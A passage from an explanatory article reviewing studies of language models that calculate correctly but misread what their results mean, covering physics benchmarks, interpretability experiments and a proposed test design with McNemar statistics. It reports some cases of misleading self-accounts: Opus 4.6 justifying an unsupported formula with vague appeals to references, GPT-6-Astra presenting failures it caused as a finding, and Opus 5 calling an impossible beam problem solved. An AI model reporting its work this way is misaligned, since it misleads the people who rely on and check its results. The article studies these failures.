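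Another version of this mistake, listed in the judge's instructions, is answering a yes-or-no question with a transformation law. A transformation law describes how a quantity changes under, say, a rotation. If the question is whether a theory has a certain symmetry, a correct law contains the answer, but a model that stops there has left out the conclusion. This would be a calculation-concept gap, but the published counts don't show how often it happened because they combine it with formatting errors in the instruction-following class. In one such formatting error, Sonnet 5 found both correct solutions to a problem but failed because it didn't put them in a box.

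Some correct answers don't follow from the working above them. Averaged over the 39 models, this was true of 7.2% of correct answers. The rate was about 20 to 40% for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to derive a number called the central charge, $c$, which depends on a parameter $\lambda$. Its last line of working simplifies to $c = 2$, whatever $\lambda$ is. It then wrote

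$$c = -12\lambda^2 + 12\lambda - 2$$

which is correct, and referred to "careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". It had most likely remembered the formula. The 7.2% is only a rough figure, because the judge's labels agreed with those of human experts in just 73% of sampled cases.

### Two meanings of "anomaly"

*Grading the Unspoken* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains twelve questions about quantum field theory and string theory, none of which requires a final formula. Most ask why a well-known statement is true. Experts usually skip part of the reasoning because they find it obvious. An answer can earn one point for each of five things: a correct statement, the relevant concepts, a chain of reasoning, the step that experts skip, and some further insight.

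Nearly every model got the statement right. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the skipped step for 11 of the 12 questions, GPT-5.2 for 7, and the other models for 1 to 6.

One question concerns a theory of particles on a flat surface, with a whole-number constant $k$. A particle of charge $n$ has spin $n^2/2k$, and moving it once around a particle of charge $m$ multiplies the quantum state by $e^{2\pi i nm/k}$. The task is to explain why the theory can be bosonic only if $k$ is even. Bosons have whole-number spin, and fermions, such as electrons, have half-integer spin. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated that a particle of charge $k$ has spin $k/2$, which is half-integer when $k$ is odd, and concluded that the theory is then fermionic.

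The number and the conclusion are right, but the reasoning that connects them is missing. Charge 1 has a fractional spin too, even when $k$ is even, and that doesn't make the theory fermionic. Charge $k$ matters because moving it around any other particle changes nothing, so it behaves like an ordinary particle, and its spin determines whether the theory is fermionic.

GPT-5.2 did mention this requirement. The graders gave it the point, and Yu and colleagues print its answer as a success. But in the quoted passage the model picks the wrong particle, one with charge $(k+1)/2$. For $k = 3$ that is charge 2, and moving it around charge 1 multiplies the state by $e^{4\pi i/3}$, which is not 1.

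Question 11 presents two common statements about symmetries with an "anomaly" and involves no calculation. The first is that such a symmetry holds in the classical version of a theory but fails in the quantum version. The second is that physicists can use a symmetry and its anomaly to compare a quantum theory at short and long distances. If the anomaly has destroyed the symmetry, it is hard to see how anyone could still use it.

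Physicists use the word "anomaly" in two senses. Quantum effects destroy a symmetry that has an Adler–Bell–Jackiw anomaly, so the quantity it would have conserved is no longer conserved. A symmetry with a 't Hooft anomaly survives, and its quantity stays conserved, but nobody can consistently "gauge" it, which means turning it into the kind of symmetry that comes with a force, like the one behind electromagnetism. This second kind of anomaly is the same at all distances, which makes the comparison possible.

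Yu and colleagues then added a hint to the question. In version B, they told the model to check whether "anomaly" means exactly the same in both statements, and in version C, they told it to distinguish different notions of anomaly. They tried all three versions on nine models, one of them in two settings. The total score rose from 18 out of 50 on the original question to 26 with version B and 25 with version C. Qwen3.5-397b went from 0 to 4 with version B, but only to 2 with version C. GPT-4.1 fell from 3 to 1 with version B and to 2 with version C.

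Yu and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge but the original wording did not trigger it. This is convincing for Qwen, because the hint suggests that there may be two meanings without saying what they are, so the model had to supply both itself. The other increases are weaker evidence. Most were a single point, which could be chance because each score seems to come from one answer, and the hint gives away part of the solution. Still, the result resembles the beam result, where Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted impossible loads until it was asked directly about collapse.

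The study doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, scored 4 on all three versions, so it didn't need the hint.

### Failed runs reported as a finding

The clearest recent case of the gap in a top model comes from outside physics. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

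In one task, GPT-6-Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6-Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. The 22% was a real result, but it reflected the limit GPT-6-Astra had chosen.

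The same model solved 49 of 50 research problems in physics, but an expert had already decided what to calculate in those problems and which quantity would answer the question. In the pilot experiment, the model had to work out for itself what its number meant. Chandra and colleagues make a related point about their own test, that a concrete calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to apply it to.

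Newer models still have this problem. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. A model can interpret every result correctly and still misjudge which one matters. Similarly, when Chandra and colleagues asked agents to propose new physics problems, the agents dwelt on details that a human might not find interesting.

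## What the cases share and how the failure is explained

ChatGPT's two missiles and GPT-6-Astra's failed runs are more than three years apart, but in both cases the model got a number right and was wrong about what that number measured. A textbook problem shows the same mistake in a few lines of algebra. In *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, Bralin and Rebello (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini 408 problems, five times each, and it solved 94% of them on every attempt. In one of the problems it did not solve every time, a particle moves counterclockwise around a circle at constant speed. Its acceleration is (6, 4) metres per second squared at one moment and (4, −6) three seconds later, before it has completed a full turn. The task is to find the radius.

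The two accelerations are at right angles, because 6 × 4 + 4 × (−6) = 0. The model considered only a quarter turn. But a counterclockwise quarter turn would change (6, 4) into (−4, 6), which is the exact opposite of the stated acceleration. The particle has made three-quarters of a turn, so a full turn takes four seconds and the radius is

$$r = \frac{aT^2}{4\pi^2} = \frac{7.21 \times 4^2}{4\pi^2} \approx 2.9\ \text{m}$$

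A quarter turn in three seconds would give 26 metres, nine times too much.

The table compares this case with nine others.

| Case | Correct result | Missed conclusion | Form of failure | Did a direct question help? | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two missiles, ChatGPT, 2023 | They cover 500 miles in a minute | They are 500 miles apart a minute before impact | Wrong conclusion | No, only a strong hint did | No known retest |
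| Random matrix, GPT-4, 2023 | A probability of 0.289 | More than a quarter are invertible | Wrong conclusion | Not tested | o1-preview got it right |
| Salt molecule, GPT-4, 2023 | The subtraction, but from a wrong speed | Nothing moves that fast | Impossible result accepted | Not tested | o1-preview got it right |
| Moving wire loop, models up to January 2025 | The magnetic flux | Which way the current flows | Wrong conclusion | No, the question already asked for it | Late-2025 models were sometimes right |
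| Particle on a circle, o3-mini, 2025 | The accelerations are at right angles | It made three-quarters of a turn | Wrong conclusion | Not tested | No known retest |
| Harvest savings, o3, 2025 | $275 × 1,181 weeks | No harvest season lasts 23 years | Impossible result accepted | Not tested | GPT-5 scored about the same on the whole set |
| Overloaded beams, Opus 5, 2026 | The collapse limit | The beam can't carry the load | Often stated, but not acted on | Yes | Opus 5.5 rejected them all |
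| Overloaded beams, Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 | The collapse limit, when asked for it | The beam can't carry the load | Impossible result accepted | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon accepted few but often gave no answer |
| Gauge reading, Fable 5.1, 2026 | The beam's end rises | The problem contradicts itself | Stated, but not acted on | Not tested | No known retest of a later Fable, but Opus 5.5 rejected it |
| Pilot experiment, GPT-6-Astra, 2026 | 22% of runs gave no answer | Its own length limit caused this | Wrong conclusion | Not tested | November models still struggled to pick out key findings |

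In almost every row, the model only had to compare its number with something outside the calculation, such as the beam's limit, the speed of light or the length of a year. None of these comparisons is harder than the calculation before it.

The table can't show how common the gap is, because people reported these cases after something had gone wrong. The mildest form, a correct number with no conclusion, doesn't appear, perhaps because graders usually mark such an answer correct. Only the beam rows include a proper test of whether a direct question helps, so they are stronger evidence than the others for choosing between explanations.

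### Formulas without a picture of the situation

Perhaps a model learns which formulas go with which wording but has no internal representation of the beam or the missiles. Strohmaier and colleagues explained errors on word problems this way. The strongest evidence comes from a network that had never been trained on physics texts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and learned to predict the next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that each planet would stay where it was.

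Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They trained the network further on examples that included the true force and had it predict the force in other cases. Software then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was

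$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't contain the distance, so a planet would feel the same pull close to its sun as far away. The task was possible, because a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame much of this failure on the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave smaller networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions they could use. The physics explains why this matters. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet of mass $m$ moves so that

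$$\vec r_{\text{next}} \approx 2\vec r_{\text{now}} - \vec r_{\text{before}} + \frac{\vec F}{m}\,\Delta t^2$$

A network given only two positions therefore needs something like the force to predict the next one, while a network given 100 can fit an ellipse and follow it. Liu and colleagues could read the force almost perfectly from the internal values of the two-position network ($R^2 \approx 0.999$, where 1 is perfect). In the 100-position network, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well ($R^2 \approx 0.9$).

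The network given 100 positions seems to represent the orbit as an ellipse, as Kepler did, but without Newton's forces. However, finding the force inside a network doesn't prove that the network could use it for a new task, the ability that Vafa and colleagues tested.

A language model doing arithmetic differs greatly from either network because it has read Newton's law many times, can write it down and works through it in steps. The orbit network, which never had the formula, shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned the law. It doesn't show that a language model that writes out the law has no picture of the situation.

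Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the other forces. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and didn't mention gravity. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the force is a constant divided by $r^2$, and a single known value fixes the constant. In the example prompt, the force is $2.91 \times 10^{-5}$ at a distance of 27.0 from the sun, so it should be about $3.23 \times 10^{-5}$ at the last position, where the distance is 25.6. Across five solar systems, most of the models' predictions were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so this looks more like a failure to recognise where it applied than ignorance of the law.

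If a model has no picture of the situation, it should also fail when someone asks about the situation directly. The moving loop fits this prediction, as does an olympiad answer in *PhysElite* where Claude Opus 4.6 took "rope tension is zero" to mean that the whole system was in free fall. Of 100 wrong answers by that model, 64 came from misreading the problem, misreading its geometry, or misapplying a physical law, and only 6 came from purely numerical mistakes.

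The beam and disk results contradict the explanation, at least for recent models. When asked only whether each new design was possible, Opus 5 was always right. Yang and Wang found that the stated loads and speeds alone separated possible from impossible designs about as well as chance. In their earlier study, 13 of the 14 models rejected impossible problems 279 times and named the right flaw in 275 of those replies, which is hard to do without some representation of what is wrong.

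### Knowledge that the task does not call up

A model may know what a number implies but not use that knowledge unless the task asks for it. Both the yes-or-no question about collapse and the reworded question about anomalies support this. Bralin and Rebello describe an older example, in which ChatGPT succeeded in five of ten attempts at a problem about a mass sliding down a circular track. It didn't evaluate its solution by default, but its evaluation improved when the prompt asked it to say whether the solution was plausible.

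A direct question can also hint at its answer, since asking whether a beam can reach a load suggests that it might not. But a model that only followed the hint would also reject valid beams, and neither Opus 5 nor Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected any.

If this explanation is right, a question that points to the missing conclusion without revealing it should fix the failure, and the original answer should contain no sign of the conclusion. The beams that Gemini accepted fit both predictions. The wire loop contradicts the first, because the exam required the direction of the current and the models still got it wrong. Opus 5 contradicts the second whenever it writes that a beam would collapse and then reports the problem as solved.

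Besides harder problems, Yang and Wang gave models 20 standard mechanics problems that each contained a flaw. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject the problem in 23 of 60 cases. In 11 of those 23 replies, the model stated the flaw anyway, so it had recalled the relevant knowledge. In the other 12, it did not mention the flaw, although all three models solved nearly all the valid problems at this level.

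### A practised pattern that overrides the result

Models also sometimes give the answer to a more familiar problem than the one asked. If this causes the failure, their wrong answers should match the answers to the familiar problems, and they should often fail on well-known problems that have been slightly changed.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested this by changing one condition in a problem so that the usual method no longer worked, for example by pushing an approximation outside its valid range or reversing a sign or direction. The weakest of nine model configurations failed 36% of the changed problems whose original versions it had solved, and the strongest failed 3%. Turning on reasoning helped every model but didn't eliminate the failures or prompt the models to check whether the usual method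 still applied.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes a similar tendency to stick to learned patterns when the context changes. It compares this to people's weak "inhibitory control", the ability to hold back a habitual response. Some of the researchers it cites attribute the tendency to training on next-word prediction, which rewards completing common patterns.

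Habit may explain the error about the particle on a circle, because two directions at right angles suggest a quarter turn. It could also explain the wire loop, where models kept choosing the same wrong direction instead of guessing. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* reports that in quantum field theory, even the stronger models sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question requires.

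But the same habit can also produce the reverse, a wrong number with the right meaning. In Decay World, models got the direction right but the numbers wrong, and Zhang attributes the wrong numbers to models slipping back into ordinary physics. Because an overriding pattern can spoil either the number or its meaning, it doesn't explain why only the meaning fails.

The beam problems are also hard to explain this way. Opus 5 assumed a stronger support than the problem allowed only where that made an impossible problem solvable, but a fixed habit would have shown up on the valid beams too. The habit could plausibly be to assume that every problem has a solution, but that would fit almost any case where a model accepts an impossible problem, so it doesn't predict much.

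### Irrelevant numbers inside the network

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, looked inside models for a related effect. In one problem, they asked for the kinetic energy of a two-kilogram object moving at six metres per second, and also mentioned that the laboratory floor has an area of 10 square metres. The answer is 36 joules, whatever the floor area. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, gave that answer for floors of 10, 20, 40 and 80 square metres, but it assigned the correct answer a probability 2.8 times lower for the largest floor than for the smallest.

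Mishra and colleagues built 155 sets of four such problems and used algebra software to prove that the detail they varied couldn't affect the answer. They called a model sensitive to a set if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive to 70 of the 140 sets in the main test, and Llama-3.1-8B to 32. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the answer. When the answer was a torque of 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 made the correct answer about 23,000 times less probable.

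Mishra and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the values in each of Qwen's 28 layers at the end of the prompt, before Qwen had written anything. At layer 18, the classifier ranked a sensitive set above an insensitive one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that used only Qwen's uncertainty about its next word reached 73%, and the difference could be due to chance. The classifier shows that layer 18 contains information about the sensitivity, but not that the sensitivity arises there.

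Switching off parts of the network gives better evidence of that. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For 20 strongly affected sets, switching off four heads in layer 16 of Qwen removed the drop in confidence and usually reversed it. One head accounted for nearly all of this effect. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and Qwen's accuracy on 40 other sets stayed at about 70%. The same method had no reliable effect in Llama or in a larger reasoning model from DeepSeek, so the location may be specific to Qwen.

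The experiment supports the idea that something irrelevant can compete with the correct result inside a model. But it measured confidence, and Qwen was often still right. The competing item was also usually a nearby number in the prompt rather than a familiar formula, and the experiment didn't test whether Qwen could interpret its answers.

### A conclusion that gets lost before the answer

In some failures, the model writes the right conclusion and then gives a wrong answer. Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026), in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, studied this with the Novel Operator Test, which uses logic instead of physics. An operator combines two true-or-false values into one, as "and" does. The test has four standard operators and four less common ones with invented names. A ninth, ZENT, follows the same rule as the standard "exclusive or", which gives True when exactly one of its two inputs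 is True. Every prompt includes the operator's full rule.

Each problem is a chain, such as

$$((A\ \text{ZENT}\ B)\ \text{ZENT}\ C)\ \text{ZENT}\ D$$

If B is False and the others are True, the three steps give True, False and True, so the answer is True. Rao and colleagues tested five models on chains of up to ten steps, with 50 problems for most combinations of operator and length.

On seven-step chains, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 mistakes in 450 problems. In all 31, it worked out every step correctly, arrived at True and then answered False. In a separate test with chains that mixed several operators, 17 of its 19 mistakes also had correct steps and a wrong answer. Rao and colleagues showed the 31 faulty solutions to models in new conversations and asked what value the last step had produced. Claude answered correctly all 31 times and GPT-4o 30 times. In another set of 300 seven-step problems,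 Claude made 34 mistakes with the ordinary prompt and none when the prompt made it look up each step in the operator's table.

The effect is real but limited. GPT-4o and o3-mini made almost no mistakes on the longer chains, and Claude made only five in 450 problems at eight steps. When Rao and colleagues reran the 31 problems with the same settings, Claude repeated the error in fewer than half of them. The ordinary prompt also asked only for True or False, and Claude wrote out steps anyway, which may have contributed to the errors.

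Some of Claude's errors in the test were of a different kind. One invented operator, DREM, gives True when its two inputs match. On two-step chains, all 14 of Claude's wrong answers for DREM were the ones ordinary "and" would have given. In these cases Claude had used a familiar rule in place of the one in the prompt, and the conclusion itself was wrong.

In both the seven-step chains and Opus 5's beams, the errors all went one way. Claude never turned a correct False into True, and Opus 5 never rejected a valid beam. Each model seems to have had a default answer that it sometimes gave despite its own working. Claude only had to copy its last value, though, while Opus 5 had to choose a single status for several answers, some of them valid. The environmental-science study found another version of the failure, in which a model correctly labelled a quantity as an average over a layer and then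 used it in the calculation as a flow through the surface.

If the conclusion gets lost at the end, a reader should be able to find it in the working. More knowledge or better calculation shouldn't help much, which fits the finding that the Python tool didn't improve Opus 5's rejections. Changing how a model reports its answer should help, but separate statuses gave mixed results.

Other cases contradict this explanation. GPT-4 never concluded that more than a quarter of random matrices are invertible, so it had no conclusion to lose. Gemini accepted beams without showing any comparison with the limit. A model may reach a conclusion without writing it down, and Yang and Wang warn that visible reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. But if the explanation relies on unwritten conclusions, no written reply could count against it.

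The beam results therefore need at least two explanations: Opus 5 lost a conclusion it had reached, and Gemini didn't use knowledge it had. The wire loop case fits neither explanation. It is better evidence that a model lacks a picture of the situation or follows a wrong habit.

### Rewards for final answers

Training could cause several of these failures. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its final answer matches the answer key, and every training problem has a solution. The model is then never rewarded for answering "cannot solve" or for explaining what the number means. Yang and Wang cite a similar argument, that scoring by accuracy alone rewards a model for guessing rather than admitting it can't answer.

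The experiment with penalties fits the argument, since both older Opus models rejected every impossible disk when wrong answers were penalized. But the penalty was only an instruction in the prompt, and it also reminded the models that they could decline. The experiment shows that stated incentives affect a model's willingness to answer, but it doesn't show that training created the habit of answering.

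The cases in the table provide no direct evidence that training on final answers causes the gap. They compare finished models, and the developers may have changed many things between versions. A proper test would train two copies of the same model on the same problems, rewarding one for the correct answer alone and the other for also explaining what the answer means. Both copies would then be given impossible designs to see whether they point out the problem.

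The orbit experiments come closest to such a comparison, although they varied how many past positions the networks saw, not the reward. Liu and colleagues rewarded every network for accurately predicting the next position. The networks that saw two past positions encoded the force precisely, while those that saw 100 encoded the ellipse instead and made better predictions. In that simple setting, the reward alone didn't determine whether a network learned the underlying physics.

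## How to test whether a model connects a calculation to its meaning

Scoring only the final answer to a calculation can't show whether a model knows what the result implies, or whether it uses that knowledge. If two models each get 180 of 200 calculations right, both score 90%, even if one knows what all 180 results imply and the other doesn't know what any of them imply.

Reading the model's working helps, because a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that people who checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers to olympiad mathematics problems found it sound in only 58. But sound working can still end with a number, without showing what it means, so a test also has to include questions about the meaning.

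### Four questions about a paddling pool

*Physical-Hazard Evaluation of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a small 2026 study in a journal for research by high-school students, includes a question about a family who want to put an inflatable pool on their apartment balcony. With a few invented facts added, the same situation can supply a whole test. Say that the pool is round and 3 metres across, that the family will fill it half a metre deep, and that a sign gives the most the balcony can carry as 2 tonnes. A cubic metre of water weighs a tonne, so the water weighs

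$$\pi \times 1.5^2 \times 0.5 \approx 3.5\ \text{tonnes}$$

and the balcony can't hold it. The model gets these facts in four separate conversations, each with a different question:

| Condition | Question to the model | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation alone | How much will the water weigh? | 3.5 tonnes |
| Number supplied | The water will weigh 3.5 tonnes. Can the balcony carry it? | No |
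| Calculation, then meaning | How much will the water weigh, and can the balcony carry it? | 3.5 tonnes, and no |
| Full task | The water needs 10 grams of cleaning powder per tonne. How much powder should the family buy? | 35 grams, with a warning not to fill the pool there |

In the full task, the sign is the only mention of the balcony's strength. The model needs the weight of the water to work out how much powder to use, so it already has the important number and only has to recognize that the weight also matters for the balcony. The conversations are separate because answering one question can help with the next, as it did for Singh's students when they did a calculation just before the matching conceptual question.

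Every item also needs a second version with the opposite conclusion. In the balcony example, the sign could give the limit as 5 tonnes. The calculation stays the same, but now the family can go ahead. A model that always warns would get all the overloaded balconies right and all the safe versions wrong.

Yang and Wang came close to this design by measuring limit calculations, yes-or-no judgments and full answers separately. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) came closer in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, though they studied software agents (programs that carry out a task step by step) rather than physics. They wrote 1,200 situations, each with a log of past events and a list of rules in order of priority. Four facts in the log determined which rule applied and therefore what to do next.

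JEV, a fast model that picks an option without writing any reasoning, answered questions about those facts almost perfectly. When it received only the facts and the rules, it chose the right action every time, but when it had to work from the log, it was right only 79% of the time. Adding the relevant facts to the log raised this to 97%, while adding the same amount of irrelevant text lowered it to 75%. The irrelevant text served as a control, because any extra text might change how a model behaves. A test with the pool could include a similar control by supplying the pool's price instead of the water's weight.

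Most of the errors made by GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, were misreadings, although its scores of 93% from the log and 100% from the facts looked like a milder case of the same problem. It had read all four facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. The measures below therefore count only the items that a model calculated correctly.

Before testing any model, Li and colleagues also checked that the facts settled the answer. If two situations share the same facts but call for different actions, a model given those facts can still choose wrongly, and the error doesn't show a flaw in the model. The original pool question fails this check because it doesn't say how much the balcony can hold and relies on what a typical balcony can hold.

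### From counts to a gap

Let $K$ mean that the calculation is right and $C$ that the conclusion is right, both in the condition that asks for one and then the other. $P(C|K)$ is then the share of correct conclusions among the items with a correct calculation. The raw gap is the rest:

$$\text{raw gap} = 1 - P(C|K)$$

This mixes models that don't know what the number implies with models that know but fail to connect it to their own result. The supplied-number control separates them. Let $S$ mean that the model reaches the right conclusion on the same item when it receives the correct number. Then

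$$1 - P(C|K) = \underbrace{P(S|K) - P(C|K)}_{\text{failed integration}} + \underbrace{1 - P(S|K)}_{\text{missing knowledge}}$$

In an invented example, a model calculates 180 of 200 items correctly and draws the right conclusion on 144 of those, so $P(C|K)$ is 144/180 = 0.80 and the raw gap is 0.20. When it is given the number, it draws the right conclusion on 171 of the same 180, or 0.95. Failed integration therefore accounts for 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 of the gap and missing knowledge for the other 0.05, so teaching this model more physics wouldn't help much.

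Suppose that on the full task the model again gets those 180 calculations right but states the conclusion without being asked on only 108. The gap is then 0.40, and half of it appears only because the model wasn't asked for the conclusion.

"Missing knowledge" is a slightly inaccurate name, since a model given the number can also fail because the question is bad. The measured value for failed integration can be negative, which would mean the model does better after its own calculation than when it is given the number, perhaps because the working helps it recall the physics.

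The share of a model's wrong conclusions that follow a correct calculation is a misleading measure, because it also depends on how often the model miscalculates. Li and colleagues tested models on a larger set of situations. After reading every measured fact correctly, GPT-6.1 chose wrongly about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the small model Kev-9B. But GPT-6.1 looks worse if we count only wrong decisions, since it had read every fact correctly in 85% of them, compared with 49% for Kev-9B. This is because GPT-6.1 misread so little that few of its errors involved a misreading.

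On yes-or-no questions with balanced twins, a model that guesses at random has a raw gap of 0.5, not 1. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), which measured how often models fail to use a concept after correctly answering a question about it, doubled the error rate for this reason. On that scale, 0 is perfect, 1 is guessing, and the invented model's 0.20 becomes 0.40.

### Thirty changes against three

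Models don't answer identically every time, so the difference between 144 and 171 could be luck. The totals don't settle this, but the individual items do:

| | Right with the number supplied | Wrong with the number supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Right after its own calculation | 141 | 3 |
| Wrong after its own calculation | 30 | 6 |

The model performed the same in both conditions on 147 items, so these items don't help determine which condition is easier. On the other 33, it did better on 30 and worse on 3 when it received the number.

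McNemar's test looks only at those 33. If supplying the number made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In 33 tosses one expects 16.5 heads, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{33}/2 \approx 2.87$. Thirty is 4.7 standard deviations above that. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance, which simplifies to

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-3)^2}{30+3} \approx 22.1$$

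where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of changes in each direction. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. A split as uneven as 30 to 3 would come up about once in 700,000 sets of tosses.

Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, because the number of changes is always whole, while the 3.84 comes from a smooth curve. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does this when it compares two ways of measuring the same model. Here it gives 20.5 instead of 22.1, still well above 3.84. The approximation gets worse with few changes, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25.

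The statistic measures how strong the evidence is, not how large the gap is. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a new method, tested on 20 problems, fixes 8 that an old one got wrong and breaks 1 that it got right. The improvement of 0.35 is more than twice the 0.15 above, but the evidence for it is far weaker, because a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 happens by chance about 4% of the time. It therefore makes sense to report a range along with the test. For the invented model, the 95% range for failed integration is about 0.09 to 0.21.

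### Heat shields, with separate marks for result and reasoning

Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026), in *TPS-CalcBench*, published a test that marks a result and the reasoning behind it separately. Its 420 problems, taken from a graduate textbook, concern the air flow and heating that engineers have to calculate when they design heat shields for very fast aircraft and spacecraft. A number within 10% of the reference counts as acceptable. For the reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gives each solution 0, 1 or 2 points on eight criteria, modelled on what a senior engineer would check in a junior colleague's work. With $s_i$ for the points on a criterion and $w_i$ for its weight, the score is

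$$S = 100 \times \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\,\frac{s_i}{2}$$

The choice of formula has a weight of 0.20. Physical plausibility and the interpretation of the result have 0.10 each.

Zheng and colleagues then counted the solutions with an acceptable numerical answer but a reasoning score below 70, and reported them as a share of all scored solutions. The middle column below shows them as a share of acceptable answers instead, to match $P(C|K)$.

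| Model | Acceptable number, weak reasoning (% of all solutions) | The same (% of acceptable numbers) | Interpretation (average, out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6 | 16 | 1.77 |
| GLM-5 | 14.3 | 19 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.8 | 19 | 1.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.9 | 18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.3 | 23 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.5 | 40 | 0.90 |

Gemini 3 Flash looks best in the first column and worst in the second. It got few numbers right, so few of its solutions could combine a correct number with weak reasoning.

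Weak reasoning is different from the calculation-concept gap, though. A solution that never interprets its result but is otherwise perfect gets 90 points, and it would still get 80 if it also lost every point for plausibility. Both scores count as good reasoning. Low scores can come from a different kind of mistake. In one problem, GPT-5.2 had to show that certain forces on a vehicle, suitably scaled, stop depending on its speed when it flies fast enough. It reached the right conclusion but used a theory that works only at more moderate supersonic speeds, and got 20 points.

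The separate mark for interpretation measures the gap between calculating a result and understanding it much more closely. But the published averages include solutions with wrong numbers, so a test of the gap would have to average the marks only for solutions with correct numbers.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a seven-step prompt whose last two steps were to check whether the result was plausible and to explain what it meant. Sonnet 4.5's interpretation score rose from 1.33 to 1.72, while its scores for choosing formulas and for calculating rose by only 0.02 and 0.03. So it could interpret many of its results but didn't do so without these steps. The steps follow the marking criteria almost one by one, so some of the gain may come from showing the model what would be marked.

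### Dangers that nobody asked about

The heat-shield problems are openly about physics, but the physics is hidden in the balcony-pool study. In each of its 12 questions, someone describes a dangerous plan and asks about something else. The pool's owner asks how to stop the water going green. Another person wants to tip a tall, full freezer onto one corner and walk it across the kitchen alone, and asks how long to wait before switching it back on.

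Eight models answered each question four times, and four AI judges decided whether the answers pointed out the danger. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.00, GPT-5.5 0.95, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.67 and Grok 4.3 0.41. When a model missed the danger, it was asked in one more message whether anything about the situation could go wrong or be unsafe. With these second answers counted, every model scored at least 0.94.

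Grok evidently knew about most of the dangers but didn't mention them unprompted. Similarly, Opus 5 recognised overloaded beams reliably only when it had to answer yes or no. The follow-up question contains a hint, since people rarely ask whether a safe plan is unsafe. The study tried to limit this problem by including two harmless situations, one of which was a grandmother's worry that a small fish tank will use up a baby's oxygen overnight. The models wrongly raised an alarm about 6% of the time. But these situations never included the follow-up question, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms the question would have caused.

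A question about a wallpaper steamer produced the reverse pattern, a correct warning without the physics behind it. Steam at 100 °C burns much worse than water at 100 °C because it releases about 2,300 kilojoules per kilogram when it condenses on the skin. The condensed water releases only about 270 more as it cools to skin temperature. Most answers warned about the steam, but only 9% explained this mechanism, and 12% did after the follow-up. The judges may have been strict about the wording, because their reference answer described this exact mechanism.

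This is a pilot study, as its author says. A single person wrote and checked the questions, no outside experts reviewed them, and no people answered them for comparison. With 12 questions the uncertainty is large, and the author declines to rank the models. The study also doesn't check any calculation. A model that warned about the pool may have remembered common advice, and one that didn't may never have worked out the weight. The cleaning powder is included to check the calculation, because a model that answers "35 grams" must have known that the water weighs 3.5 tonnes.

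### Faulty questions and unstated expectations

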